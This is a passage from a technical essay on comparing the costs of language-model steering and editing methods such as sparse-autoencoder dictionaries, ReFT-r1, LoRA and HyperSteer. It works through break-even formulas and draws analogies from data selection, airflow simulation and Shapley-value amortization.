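| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score. The increases in the table are 41%, 37% and 13%, which average 30%, so the 52.52% may be an average over individual dictionaries.

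Even 30% is probably too high. They formed several groups of candidates for each dictionary, some as small as a single latent, tested how well each group steered, and kept the best. Some groups would have scored best by luck, which inflates the reported score. A fair test would choose the group on one set of instructions and score it on another, as AxBench does with steering strengths.

Measuring quality took much longer than training in this study. Training all 90 dictionaries took about 114 hours on two A800 GPUs. Testing how well they steered took 15 to 23 hours per dictionary, or roughly 1,600 hours in total, plus about $5 each for the judge. A cost comparison that includes training but not these tests can leave out most of the expense.

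### Counting the concepts that a filter drops

Any filter can raise the average score by discarding difficult concepts. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore plots the score against coverage, the share of concepts that remain after filtering. It used 500 AxBench concepts at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Its filter uses a language model to consider both what activates a latent and what the latent does to the output. This filter and the output score used the same steered replies, so neither could benefit from better steering.

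The area under the curve was 30.5% larger with the new filter than with the output score, and 23.2% larger than with no filter, so the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. In Wang and colleagues' tests, filtering by output score had improved scores by more than 70%. The two studies used different dictionaries and concepts, but engineers can't yet rely on a filter that helped so much in one and hurt in the other.

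The gains are also small in absolute terms. The average score was 0.140 with no filter, and a 23.2% improvement raises it to about 0.17. That is still far below the 0.543 that ReFT-r1 averaged in AxBench without dropping any concepts.

Using more than one latent can also improve selection. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the latents whose activity best predicts a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Dictionaries often split one concept among several latents, and some lower-scoring latents steer about as well as the top-scoring ones. An engineer who tests only the highest-ranked latent may therefore attribute poor steering to the dictionary when the ranking is at fault.

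### Equal tuning effort

Each method should get the same tuning budget, measured in money or trial replies. Giving each the same number of settings to try would be unfair, because each LoRA trial requires a training run, while each steering vector trial requires only new replies. AxBench tried 14 strengths per concept for the steering methods but only one instruction for prompting. With an equal budget, it could have had GPT-4o-mini write 14 instructions per concept and used the best one. Prompting won even without this, so equal tuning would probably have widened its lead over the dictionary.

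Testers should also tune each method for the quality they will report. For methods that both detect concepts and steer, such as ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues chose training settings based on how well the methods detected concepts. For methods that only steer, such as LoRA, they chose settings based on how well the methods steered. ReFT-r1 might have come closer to LoRA if they had tuned it for steering too.

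The prompts used for tuning must differ from those used for the final score. Suppose 14 strengths work equally well and each one's score is an average over five replies, with the standard error of 0.31 estimated above. If the errors are independent, the best of the 14 will appear about 0.53 better than it is, because the highest of 14 random draws lies on average 1.7 standard errors above the mean. This overestimate, which doesn't arise for a method with no strength to tune, is more than three times the dictionary's average score in AxBench.

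Researchers often tune competing methods over the ranges given in the original papers, as *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* does. This is a sensible minimum, but a range that suited one model may miss the best value for another. The new method also has an advantage that the sweep doesn't show, because its inventors have usually spent months adjusting it. Jørgensen and Hansen openly describe inspecting results and changing their pipeline by hand over a few rounds. They tested on forums they hadn't used in those rounds, which was a good safeguard.

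Making the methods the same size doesn't make the effort equal either. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares steering, LoRA and a relative of LoReFT on 11 tasks, and limits every method to rank 1, the smallest possible trained change. This shows which method achieves the most with very few trained parameters. But an engineer can use a larger LoRA, so a cost comparison should allow one if it fits the budget.

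### Equal access to labels

The steering methods in that study used one labelled dataset to find a direction and a second to set the strength. The fine-tuning methods used only the second, because the first contains labelled prompts and fine-tuning needs example replies. Steering therefore received more information about each task. If labels are expensive, a tester should either give both methods the same total number of labels or count the labels each method uses as part of its cost.

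The same rule applies to hypernetworks, even though they can appear to need no labels. *HyperSteer* reports separate results for concepts seen and not seen in training. Its best version came close to prompting on the seen concepts. Only the results on unseen concepts show how well the next edit will work for someone who has no examples of it. The labelled data for the seen concepts should be counted as part of setup.

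Holding quality fixed removes much of the dictionaries' supposed advantage of avoiding the need to collect examples for each concept. The pipeline that brought latents close to LoRA generally needed at least 50 tagged posts per concept, plus many posts without the tag. An engineer with those posts could compute a difference-in-means vector in seconds or train ReFT-r1 on them.

Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test either option on the tagged posts. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning, so this gap is common. Running difference-in-means, ReFT-r1 and LoRA on the same tags would show whether the latents had become better than AxBench suggested or the concepts had become easier.

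## Calculating the break-even point

Once two methods make equally good edits, the choice between them comes down to what each will have cost in total. For either method, the total is

$$T = F + Nc + Qq$$

where $F$ is the setup cost, $N$ is the number of edits, $c$ is the cost of each edit, $Q$ is the number of queries to the edited model, and $q$ is the extra running cost of each query. All the terms need the same unit.

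### The formula and its limits

Suppose method A costs more to set up, method B costs more per edit, and neither adds a running cost. Their totals are equal when

$$F_A + Nc_A = F_B + Nc_B$$

Collecting the terms in $N$ and dividing gives the break-even point:

$$N^* = \frac{F_A - F_B}{c_B - c_A}$$

The numerator is the extra amount A costs at the start, and the denominator is what A saves on each edit. The dictionary in the earlier hypothetical example costs $20,000 to set up and $10 per edit, compared with $60 per edit for steering vectors, so it breaks even at 20,000 / 50 = 400 edits. A team would spend $5,000 more with the dictionary than with steering vectors if it made 300 edits, and $5,000 less if it made 500.

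Any per-edit cost that is the same for both methods cancels out. If checking each edit takes $8.33 of a person's time with either method, $c_A$ and $c_B$ both rise by $8.33 and the break-even point stays at 400. A tester can leave such costs out of the calculation, but a team still has to budget for them.

Some pairs of methods never break even. Method A is always more expensive if it costs more to set up and at least as much per edit, and always cheaper if it costs less on both counts. The formula gives a negative number in both cases (or divides by zero if the per-edit costs are equal), so the tester has to compare the costs directly to see which method is cheaper.

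The break-even point can also exceed the number of edits a method can make. If each edit uses one latent, a dictionary with 16,384 latents can make at most 16,384 different edits. If the formula gives $N^* = 20{,}000$, the dictionary would run out of latents before it started saving money. Its builder can only recover the setup cost if $N^* \le M$, where $M$ is the number of latents that can make edits people want. $M$ is usually smaller than the dictionary, because some latents are dead, overlap with others or steer badly. Combining latents could raise the limit. Steering vectors have no such limit, because an engineer can always make another one.

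### Adding queries

If the methods have different running costs, the break-even point depends on how much people use each edit. Suppose each edit serves $r$ queries, so that $Q = rN$. Each edit then costs $c + rq$ in total, and

$$N^* = \frac{F_A - F_B}{(c_B - c_A) + r(q_B - q_A)}$$

Suppose that in the invented example, each query costs a hundredth of a cent more with the dictionary than with a steering vector. With 250,000 queries per edit, the saving on each edit falls from $50 to $25, and the break-even point doubles to 800 edits. With 500,000 queries per edit, the saving disappears and the dictionary never breaks even.

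The number of edits may already be fixed, in which case the unknown is the number of queries. If A costs more to run but is cheaper before the queries begin, its advantage lasts for

$$Q^* = \frac{N(c_B - c_A) - (F_A - F_B)}{q_A - q_B}$$

queries. The 4,600 replies worked out earlier for the topic-steering dictionary of Joshi and colleagues are the $Q^*$ for one edit, with the training of the dictionary left out.

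### How errors move the break-even point

An error in the setup cost has a simple effect. If B has no setup cost and A's is really 10% higher than the estimate, the break-even point is 10% higher too. Errors in the per-edit costs can matter much more, because the formula depends on the difference between them. Differentiating with respect to $c_B$ gives

$$\frac{\partial N^*}{\partial c_B} = -\frac{N^*}{c_B - c_A}$$

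so a small percentage error in $c_B$ changes $N^*$ by about $c_B/(c_B - c_A)$ times that percentage. The multiplier is 1.2 when the edits cost $10 and $60, but 6 when they cost $50 and $60. The table shows what happens to the break-even point with a setup cost of $20,000 when one input changes by 10%.

| Change | Edits cost $10 and $60 | Edits cost $50 and $60 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 400 | 2,000 |
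| Setup cost 10% higher | 440 | 2,200 |
| Dictionary edit 10% higher | 408 | 4,000 |
| Vector edit 10% higher | 357 | 1,250 |
| Vector edit 10% lower | 455 | 5,000 |

In the right-hand column, if the cost of a vector edit is off by 10%, the true break-even point could be anywhere from 1,250 to 5,000 edits. If a vector edit cost $50, there would be no break-even point. When per-edit costs are this close, measuring them more carefully helps more than refining the setup cost. The tester should also report the break-even point as a range.

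The formula also applies to choices within one method. Each steering vector usually needs its own search for a strength. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li et al., 2026) avoids this by training the strength together with the direction, but requires a search for good learning rates and starting sizes once for each layer of a model. With 768 extra tuning runs for that search and 14 strengths to try for each ordinary vector, the break-even point is 768 / 14, or about 55 vectors. The true number is probably higher, because each tuning run trains a vector, while trying a strength only requires generating new replies. Joint training doesn't seem to reduce quality, since in four comparisons on Gemma models, the jointly trained vectors scored slightly higher three times and slightly lower once.

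### HyperSteer: a network that writes steering vectors

HyperSteer is a hypernetwork that turns a description of a concept, such as a request to use C++ syntax, into a steering vector. It starts as a copy of the model to be steered, with some of the later layers removed and a small network added to turn the copy's final activation into a vector. Training adds this vector to the original model's activations and adjusts the hypernetwork to make the steered model better at predicting example replies from AxBench, while the original model's weights stay the same.

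The three versions tested differ in their inputs. One takes only the description of the concept as input, and another also takes the user's prompt. The strongest version takes the description and, through extra attention modules, the original model's activations on the prompt. For Gemma-2-2B, this version has 22 layers and almost exactly as many weights as the model it steers.

*HyperSteer* reports these AxBench scores, from 0 to 2, for concepts that were in the hypernetwork's training set ("seen") and concepts that were not ("unseen"):

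| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and prompt | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, description and activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

ReFT-r1 trains a separate vector for each concept, so it has no scores for unseen concepts. The strongest version of HyperSteer did better on unseen concepts than ReFT-r1 did on concepts it was trained on. But that version was trained on about 16,000 concepts, and versions trained on fewer concepts scored lower on unseen ones.

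### Where the costs cross

The team compared the methods' costs at equal loss. They trained ReFT-r1 vectors for ten concepts and recorded the vectors' average loss on test examples across five random seeds. They then trained the strongest version of HyperSteer on sets of 10 to 16,000 concepts, each including those ten, and stopped each run when it reached the same loss on the ten.

Training one ReFT-r1 vector took about 666 TFLOPs, where one TFLOP is $10^{12}$ operations. For HyperSteer, the team divided the operations in each run by $n$, the number of concepts in the training set, and fitted a curve:

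$$f(n) = 87.7 + 1521\,e^{-0.0034n}$$

HyperSteer and ReFT-r1 cost the same per concept when $f(n) = 666$, so

$$e^{-0.0034n} = \frac{666 - 87.7}{1521} \approx 0.380, \qquad n \approx \frac{0.967}{0.0034} \approx 284$$

Training separate ReFT-r1 vectors takes fewer operations than HyperSteer for fewer than 284 concepts, and more beyond that. The reported compute for each ReFT-r1 vector is uncertain by about 21 TFLOPs in either direction, so the break-even point could fall between 274 and 295 concepts. Rounding in the published exponent could move it by another four or five concepts.

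Multiplying the fitted cost per concept by the number of concepts gives the totals below, in TFLOPs.

| Concepts | HyperSteer, per concept | HyperSteer, total | ReFT-r1, total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1,558 | 15,600 | 6,700 |
| 100 | 1,170 | 117,000 | 66,600 |
| 284 | 667 | 189,400 | 189,200 |
| 350 | 550 | 192,700 | 233,200 |
| 1,155 | 118 | 135,900 | 769,500 |
| 16,000 | 88 | 1,403,000 | 10,660,000 |

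HyperSteer's total cost decreases as the number of concepts grows from about 350 to 1,155. A model with a setup cost $F$ and a constant cost $c$ per edit can't produce this decrease, because its total rises with every edit. Its average cost per edit would be $c + F/n$, which differs from the curve the team fitted. The fitted total also approaches zero as $n$ does, so it contains no fixed cost.

The drop may be real, since training on more varied concepts could help the hypernetwork learn the ten test concepts in fewer steps. It could also come from the fitted curve, which closely matches the compute per concept ($R^2 = 0.9976$) but has its errors magnified when multiplied by $n$. At 1,155 concepts, an error of 20 TFLOPs per concept would change the total by about 23,000 TFLOPs. Near the break-even point, the same error would move that point by only about ten concepts, so the estimate of 284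 is more reliable than the shape of the total.

Training HyperSteer on more concepts than needed can save computing but cost more money overall. According to the curve, training it on 1,155 concepts takes no more computing than training 204 ReFT-r1 vectors, so someone who needed just 210 edits could save operations by training HyperSteer on the larger set. But at the price Wu and colleagues paid for examples, writing 72 for each of the extra concepts would cost about $4. The computing for the whole run would cost less than a dollar at the chip speed and prices in Potts's estimate, so the extra data would cost far more than the computing saved.

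### What the equal-loss test leaves out

Equal loss on ten concepts is a narrow standard because HyperSteer had trained on all ten, so the test doesn't measure how much compute it takes to reach a given quality on a new concept. The runs also stopped when they matched ReFT-r1's loss, whereas the networks in the table of scores trained for three full passes over the data. We therefore can't conclude from the two results that HyperSteer reaches a score of 0.742 with 88 TFLOPs per concept.

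The target loss may have been slightly easier for HyperSteer to reach. The notation in *HyperSteer* suggests that this loss included ReFT-r1's penalty for weak, scattered detections, a penalty that the strongest version of HyperSteer doesn't have.

The operation count also excludes writing the example replies. Both methods need these for every concept they train on, so including their cost would barely move the break-even point, but it would make the saving a smaller share of the total cost. For 16,000 concepts, HyperSteer saves about 9.3 million TFLOPs, worth roughly $31 to $51 at Potts's rates. Writing 72 examples for each concept costs up to $69 in total with either method.

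The cost of running the hypernetwork doesn't cancel. Its strongest version writes a new vector for every prompt, while an engineer can add the same ReFT-r1 vector each time. With a 20-token description and two operations per weight per token, a hypernetwork of 2.6 billion weights needs about 0.1 TFLOPs for each query. At best, HyperSteer saves 666 − 88 = 578 TFLOPs of training per concept, so its advantage runs out after about

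$$\frac{578}{0.104} \approx 5{,}600 \text{ queries per concept}$$

An edit that serves thousands of users a day would pass that point quickly. The version that reads only the description avoids this problem, because an engineer can save and reuse its vector. It scored about the same as ReFT-r1 on seen concepts for Gemma-2-2B and better for Gemma-2-9B, but the cost test didn't include it.

A smaller hypernetwork would also take less compute to run. In a small test on Gemma-2-2B after one pass of training, cutting the network from 20 layers to 2 reduced the score on unseen concepts from 0.623 to 0.549. The saved compute might be worth the lower score for an edit that many people use, but the 2-layer version would need its own cost curve.

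### A clearer fixed cost

A hypernetwork for image generators fits the formula better. In *HyperTransport*, Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) trained it on 618 visual concepts, such as artistic styles and color treatments. It turns a description of a concept into a small adjustment to the generator's activations. An engineer can reuse the adjustment for every image, so applying it takes the same amount of computation as applying one made by LinEAS, the method they wanted to replace, which fits a separate adjustment for each concept.

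Training the hypernetwork took about 64 GPU-hours, and a new concept then takes a fraction of a second. Fitting LinEAS to the same 618 concepts took about 170 GPU-hours, or 0.275 hours each. The break-even point is therefore

$$N^* \approx \frac{64}{0.275} \approx 233 \text{ concepts}$$

The two methods produced results of nearly equal quality, even though LinEAS was trained on each of the 158 test concepts and the hypernetwork on none of them. On DMD2, one of the image generators, the hypernetwork scored 0.280 for showing the concept, and LinEAS scored 0.278. For keeping the content of the original prompt, the hypernetwork scored 0.416 and LinEAS 0.431. A tester who cares mainly about preserving the prompt might not accept the hypernetwork's lower score.

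The break-even point also depends on the generator. LinEAS takes 936 seconds per concept on DMD2 but 543 on Nitro-1-PixArt. If training the hypernetwork took 64 GPU-hours for each generator, the break-even point for Nitro-1-PixArt would be about 424 concepts.

Maiorca and colleagues report that their hypernetwork produces a new adjustment 3,600 to 7,000 times faster than LinEAS. This figure excludes setup, so it can't show how many edits someone must make before the hypernetwork saves time overall. They caution that the times aren't directly comparable for this reason, and conclude that fitting each concept separately remains competitive for small, fixed sets of concepts.

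### Gemma Scope against separate vectors

The same calculation can estimate how many supervised vectors someone could train with the compute needed to build a dictionary. Searching for a latent takes almost no compute, and both methods need a strength search, so we can set the dictionary's per-edit compute to zero and divide its setup compute by the 666 TFLOPs needed to train one vector.

We can use Potts's figure of $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations for the whole Gemma Scope suite. It is consistent with Google DeepMind's comparison, which puts the suite at 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. That model has 9.2 billion weights and was trained on 8 trillion tokens, so at six operations per weight per token, 15% of its training compute is about $6.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations.

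For a single dictionary, the calculation starts with its size. A small one for Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 latents, each with an encoder row and a decoder direction of 2,304 numbers, or about 75 million weights in total. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of this size on 4 billion tokens, so training one took about

$$6 \times 7.5 \times 10^7 \times 4 \times 10^9 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations}$$

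Collecting the activations takes more than ten times as much computation, about $2.1 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The largest dictionaries for this model have about a million latents and were trained on 16 billion tokens.

| What the setup includes | Equivalent number of ReFT-r1 vectors | Latents available |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole suite | 95 million | Over 30 million |
| One small dictionary, training only | 2,700 | 16,384 |
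| One small dictionary, all activation collection | 34,000 | 16,384 |
| One large dictionary, training only | 700,000 | 1.05 million |
| One large dictionary, all activation collection | 820,000 | 1.05 million |

If all the computing used to make the suite is counted toward editing, the break-even point is about three times the number of latents. This result depends on the model, because the figure of 666 TFLOPs per vector is for Gemma-2-2B. A vector for Gemma-2-9B would probably take about 3.5 times as much computing, which would lower the break-even point to about 27 million. To break even, people would then have to use almost every latent in the suite, although Lieberum and colleagues think that many of them overlap.

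The break-even point for a small dictionary depends on how much of the compute for collecting activations is counted. Training takes about 111 TFLOPs per latent, a sixth of the compute for a ReFT-r1 vector, so the dictionary would break even on training alone if people used about 17% of its latents. If all the compute for collecting activations is also counted, breaking even would take twice as many edits as the dictionary has latents. Stopping the language model halfway would lower the break-even point to roughly 15,000 to 18,000 vectors, which is still about as many as there are latents.

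Assigning the full collection cost to one dictionary is an extreme case, because many dictionaries can share the activations. Lieberum and colleagues trained small dictionaries at three places in each of the model's 26 layers. If those 78 dictionaries split the collection cost equally, each would break even at about 3,100 edits. But sharing only helps this much if somebody uses all 78. An engineer who wants to steer at one layer still has to collect that layer's activations, even if nobody else uses them.

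### Thousands or millions of small models

Potts argued that training thousands or even millions of small supervised models takes, in many respects, fewer resources than training one large dictionary. "Thousands" is well supported, since even a small dictionary takes as much computing as 2,700 ReFT-r1 vectors, before counting the activations. A dictionary with a million latents takes as much as 700,000 to 820,000 vectors, so "millions" is an overstatement for a single dictionary in Gemma Scope, though it is accurate for the whole suite.

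Including data also changes the break-even point. On the earlier dollar estimates, a ReFT-r1 vector costs about $0.010 to $0.012, mostly for data, and a small dictionary costs $91 to $142, including its labels and all the activation collection. The small dictionary therefore breaks even at about 9,000 to 12,000 edits, which is within its number of latents and well below the 34,000 edits calculated from operations alone. The large dictionary breaks even at about 280,000 to 350,000 edits.

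Cheaper training for ReFT-r1 would instead raise the break-even points. If half of the usual 144 examples were enough, each vector would cost about half as much and the break-even points would roughly double. The small dictionary would then need 18,000 to 24,000 edits to break even, which again exceeds its number of latents.

All these break-even points compare edits of unequal quality, because latents averaged 0.165 in AxBench and ReFT-r1 averaged 0.543. A builder could use the dictionary only for concepts where it works as well as ReFT-r1, but there may be too few of them. In a concept-by-concept comparison, Wu and colleagues report that ReFT-r1 won about 82% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Latents therefore matched or beat ReFT-r1 on at most about 36% of the concepts, a figure that assumes they tied on all of those and won none.

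If the same share held across a small dictionary, about 6,000 of its latents could each replace a ReFT-r1 vector without loss of quality. That many edits would recover the cost of training, but it would take 9,000 to 12,000 to cover the activations and labels as well. The estimate is rough because each concept's score came from only five replies, and it assumes that someone wants all 6,000 edits.

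## How other fields charge for reusable work

Researchers who choose training data, simulate airflow or explain a model's predictions also have to choose between doing the work once to build something reusable and doing new work for each use. Some have counted both kinds of work against a single budget, which sometimes reversed the ranking of the methods.

### Choosing training data

A team that fine-tunes a model for one task often starts from a large pool of examples, only some of which help. A selector scores every example so that the team can train on the best ones, but the scoring also takes computing. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which training on selected data produces a better model than training without selection when each gets 100 units of training, but selecting the data takes another 20. If the total budget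 is 100, selection leaves only 80 for training. Whether the selected data still produce the better model depends on how much the last 20 units of training would have improved it.

Yin and Rush (*Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, 2024) trained over 600 models on subsets of a 96-million-token pool to see which data selection methods were worth the compute they used. BM25, which uses the least, matches words in each example with words in samples of the target task. An embedding method makes a similar comparison with a small neural network. A perplexity method measures how well a 7-billion-parameter model predicts each example. LESS, which uses the most compute, takes gradients from a model of that size to estimate how training on each example would affect the target task.

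Their operation counts give the cost of each selector as a share of the cost of training once on the whole pool:

| Selector | Training a 7B model | Training a 13B model | Training a 70B model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BM25 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Embedding | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 34% | 18% | 3% |
| LESS | 184% | 98% | 17% |

For a 7B model, running LESS takes nearly twice as much computing as training on everything.

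When Yin and Rush gave every method the same training budget and ignored the compute used for selection, LESS consistently performed best and perplexity came closest. When selection and training shared a compute budget, BM25 and the embedding selector did better for the 7B and 13B models. LESS and perplexity, which use more compute, overtook them only for the 70B model, with a 7B model selecting the data. Yin and Rush estimate from fitted curves that the trained model must be about 5 times as large as the selecting model before perplexity selection is worth its compute, and about 10 times as large for LESS. The 70B runs support the estimate for LESS, but Yin and Rush had no model near 35B on which to check the estimate for perplexity.

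Most of the work for LESS is reusable. Preparation takes about 54 hours on one A100 GPU, and selecting the data for a task then takes under a minute. Yin and Rush therefore divided the preparation compute among several tasks. On a test of factual knowledge with a 7B model, LESS matched the best score available for the same compute when the preparation was shared by 10 tasks, and beat it at 20. In five other combinations of model and test, it matched the best score at between 2 and 10 tasks. The study had only three target tasks, so the results for more than three hold only if other tasks would benefit as much.

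The same selector can therefore rank first or rank below a method that just counts shared words, depending on whether the comparison counts the work of preparation. A fair report gives both rankings and the number of uses over which that work is spread.

### Testing at the size of the real job

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selected training examples from a pool of 5.8 million. Their selector, RDS+, uses a model's activations to find examples that resemble samples of the target tasks. A 7B model trained on 326,000 examples selected this way averaged 50.9 on seven tests, compared with 47.5 for one trained on a random selection balanced across sources. But when they counted the compute used for selection, RDS+ was worth using only for selections of at least about 326,000 examples.

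Their cost formulas show how much the size of the job matters. For a model with $N$ weights, a pool of $P$ examples and $D$ selected ones, the cost of selection relative to training is

$$\frac{2 \times 2048 \times 2NP}{2 \times 2048 \times 6ND} = \frac{P}{3D}$$

Selecting 10,000 examples therefore costs nearly 200 times as much as training on them. The ratio falls to about 6 for 326,000 examples and 0.8 for 2.5 million. (The formula seems to count two passes over the pool where one would do, so the true ratios may be half as large.)

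RDS+ becomes worthwhile even while selection still takes several times as much compute as training, because extra data improved the model slowly. With the same compute, a team could have trained on about 2.3 million random examples instead of 326,000 selected ones, but training on the entire pool gave a score of only 50.8.

Earlier studies typically selected about 10,000 examples from pools of 100,000 to 200,000. Results at that size may not hold for larger jobs, and four of the seven methods that Ivison and colleagues examined got worse when choosing from a larger pool. The cost of selection can also be hard to recover on small jobs. *Chasing Random* (2024) calculates that cost as the hourly rent of the hardware times the running time, and finds that it is far from trivial compared with the cost of training on the whole dataset. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*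 (2026), a survey, suggests as a rule of thumb that expensive selection is worthwhile only when its cost is spread over enough later training. Testers should therefore compare methods at the number of uses people expect.

### Subtracting the setup from the saving

Selecting data can also save compute within a single large training run. *D4* (2023) removed near-duplicate and overly typical documents from the training data for a 6.7B model. The model matched an ordinary one with 20% fewer training steps, saving about 4,300 GPU-hours. Finding the documents required running a small model over 400 billion tokens, which took 888 GPU-hours, so the net saving was about 3,400 GPU-hours.

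This reduces the saving from 20% of the training time to about 16%. The team also left out about a day of work on a 96-core machine because CPU time is much cheaper, but they reported the omission and its size, so anyone who disagrees can add it back. A claimed saving should likewise come with the amount of setup work, in the same unit, and a list of what that amount leaves out.

### Starting points for airflow simulations

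Aircraft designers simulate airflow with a solver that starts from a rough guess and corrects it over thousands of iterations. In *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations*, Zafar, Abuhanieh and Yiğit (2026) trained a network to supply a better guess, which the solver still corrects. To hold quality fixed, at least on three measures, they counted a run as finished only once its lift, drag and pitching moment had settled to within 1% of the values from an ordinary run.

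The network's upfront work included 24 training simulations on a coarse grid as well as the GPU training. By the usual break-even formula, the network saved enough work to make up for this after about 4 detailed simulations of SuperWing, a family of wing shapes, and about 11 of the Common Research Model, a NASA aircraft design. With all the upfront work included, running every simulation in the dataset was 2.1 times as fast for SuperWing and 2.3 times as fast for the Common Research Model.

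The training simulations explain most of the difference between 4 and 11. For SuperWing, a coarse simulation takes about a twenty-first as much computation as a detailed one, so 24 coarse simulations take little more than one detailed simulation. For the NASA design, the ratio is about a quarter, so 24 coarse simulations take about as much computation as six detailed ones. Counting only GPU time would have hidden the effect of these simulations.

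The results depend on counting one GPU-hour as equal to one hour on a 48-core computer. If a GPU-hour counts for more, the network takes longer to break even. Zafar and colleagues also stopped timing each run when it settled, which they could identify only by comparing it with the ordinary run. An engineer without that comparison would probably run the solver longer to be safe. If this added the same number of iterations with and without the network, the speed-up would shrink but the break-even point would stay the same.

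Zafar and colleagues also compared the network with a simpler way to reuse the same 24 simulations: starting each new run from the most similar finished one. On 95 new cases for the NASA design, this made the solver 1.34 times as fast on average, and the network made it 2.34 times as fast. The simple method slowed the solver down in 44 cases. This test lets readers judge whether the benefit came from the network or just from having 24 finished simulations to start from.

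In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method and judged that 60 of them had used a weak baseline. They recommend comparing methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and using an efficient standard method as the baseline. A slow baseline inflates the apparent saving from each use, which makes the break-even point look too low.

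Upfront work may never break even against a strong baseline. *DEPTHBENCHCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied how to divide a budget for testing AI-written programs that design mechanical parts. Calibrating a separate testing plan for each AI system used 2 to 6 times the budget of one evaluation. In the main test environment, these plans had an average error of 0.502, compared with 0.471 for running all 16 checks on every program, so reusing the calibration more often couldn't have made up for the budget it used.

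### Two older comparisons

Methods for explaining predictions present a choice much like the one between a hypernetwork and separate steering vectors. Shapley values divide the credit for a prediction among the input's features. Calculating them exactly means trying every combination of features, so a standard method called KernelSHAP estimates them from a sample of combinations, starting again for each prediction. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a network to produce the estimates in one pass.

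They described the result as an orders-of-magnitude speedup, which is true once the network exists. Their running times also allow a break-even calculation:

| Image dataset | Training FastSHAP | FastSHAP, per 1,000 images | KernelSHAP, per 1,000 images | Break-even point |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 694 minutes | 0.04 minutes | 454 minutes | 1,529 images |
| Imagenette | 146 minutes | 0.04 minutes | 1,090 minutes | 134 images |

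The break-even points for the same two methods differ by a factor of 11 between datasets, so using only one dataset would have been misleading. The calculation also assumes that both methods explain the images equally well. Jethani and colleagues compared accuracy more directly on tabular data, where KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per prediction to match FastSHAP on three datasets.

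Setup can also take less computation than it seems. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Stochastic Amortization* that such networks can learn from noisy estimates that take little computation, provided that the errors aren't biased in one direction. They used this method to estimate how much each training example contributes to a model's accuracy, and it became more efficient than separate calculations beyond roughly 1,000 examples.

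In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning a model once with including worked examples in every prompt. Fine-tuning a small addition to an 11-billion-weight model took about $2.7 \times 10^{16}$ operations, and each query then took about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$. Giving GPT-3 a few dozen worked examples in every prompt took about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations per query. After about 20 queries, fine-tuning had therefore used less computation in total, and the fine-tuned model was also more accurate (72.4% against 66.6%).

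Much of this saving came from using a smaller model. If the 11-billion-weight model had read the same worked examples with each query, training would have taken about 610 queries to save as much compute as it used. Caching the examples for GPT-3 would have raised the original figure from 20 queries to nearly 800. These figures are now only of historical interest, but they show that a fair comparison of editing methods needs the same model and serving software.

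### What carries over to editing

The accounting rules apply to editing with little change. A comparison should rank methods twice, once for engineers who already have the setup and once for a total budget that includes it. The dictionaries in AxBench lost even with setup left out, so including it can't improve their ranking. HyperSteer is more like LESS, because its strongest version beats ReFT-r1 on quality but needs more compute when there are few concepts.

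The size of the setup should also depend on the budget. Luo and colleagues point out that subtracting a selector's cost from a finished result is incomplete, because a team with a different budget might have chosen different data. Similarly, a team with little money might train one small dictionary for one layer, and a tester shouldn't charge that team for a large one.

The airflow study's simple reuse test also has a close equivalent, which is to build a difference-in-means vector from the same tagged posts that Jørgensen and Hansen used to choose latents.

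Other lessons depend on features that editing lacks. A team that saves money on data selection can spend it on more training, which usually improves the same model. More spending often can't improve a steering vector, because extra examples eventually stop helping. The savings are more useful for making other edits, so a total-budget comparison should count how many edits reach the required quality.

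The airflow solver also corrects most bad guesses, so a poor prediction usually just adds iterations. No similar step corrects a poor latent, so the engineer has to detect the failure and use another method. Break-even points as low as 4 or 11 uses therefore don't indicate what a dictionary could achieve.

Using a smaller model for the setup is also hard to carry over to model editing. A team can use a 7B model to choose data for a 70B model because the result is a list of texts, which any model can read. A dictionary consists of directions in one model's activations, so a team can't simply train it on a small model and use it in a large one. The team can still reuse the example texts and the list of wanted edits.

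FastSHAP's task was also easier in one respect, because people could train it on the same kind of images they later wanted to explain. A dictionary's builder usually doesn't know which edits people will request.

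## Allowing for unknown demand, model updates and missing concepts

The hypothetical dictionary breaks even at 400 edits only if it has a usable latent for every edit and the model doesn't change before the last one. Its builder would also have to know in advance that people will request that many edits. When these assumptions fail, the break-even point usually rises, although it can fall if people also use the dictionary for other work.

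### Missing concepts

Coverage is the share of wanted edits for which a dictionary holds a usable latent. Call it $h$. Suppose an engineer always tries the dictionary first, at a cost of $c_A$, and falls back on the other method, at a cost of $c_B$, when no latent works. With a setup cost of $F$, the total equals that of using the other method for everything when

$$F + N\left[c_A + (1-h)c_B\right] = Nc_B$$

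which gives

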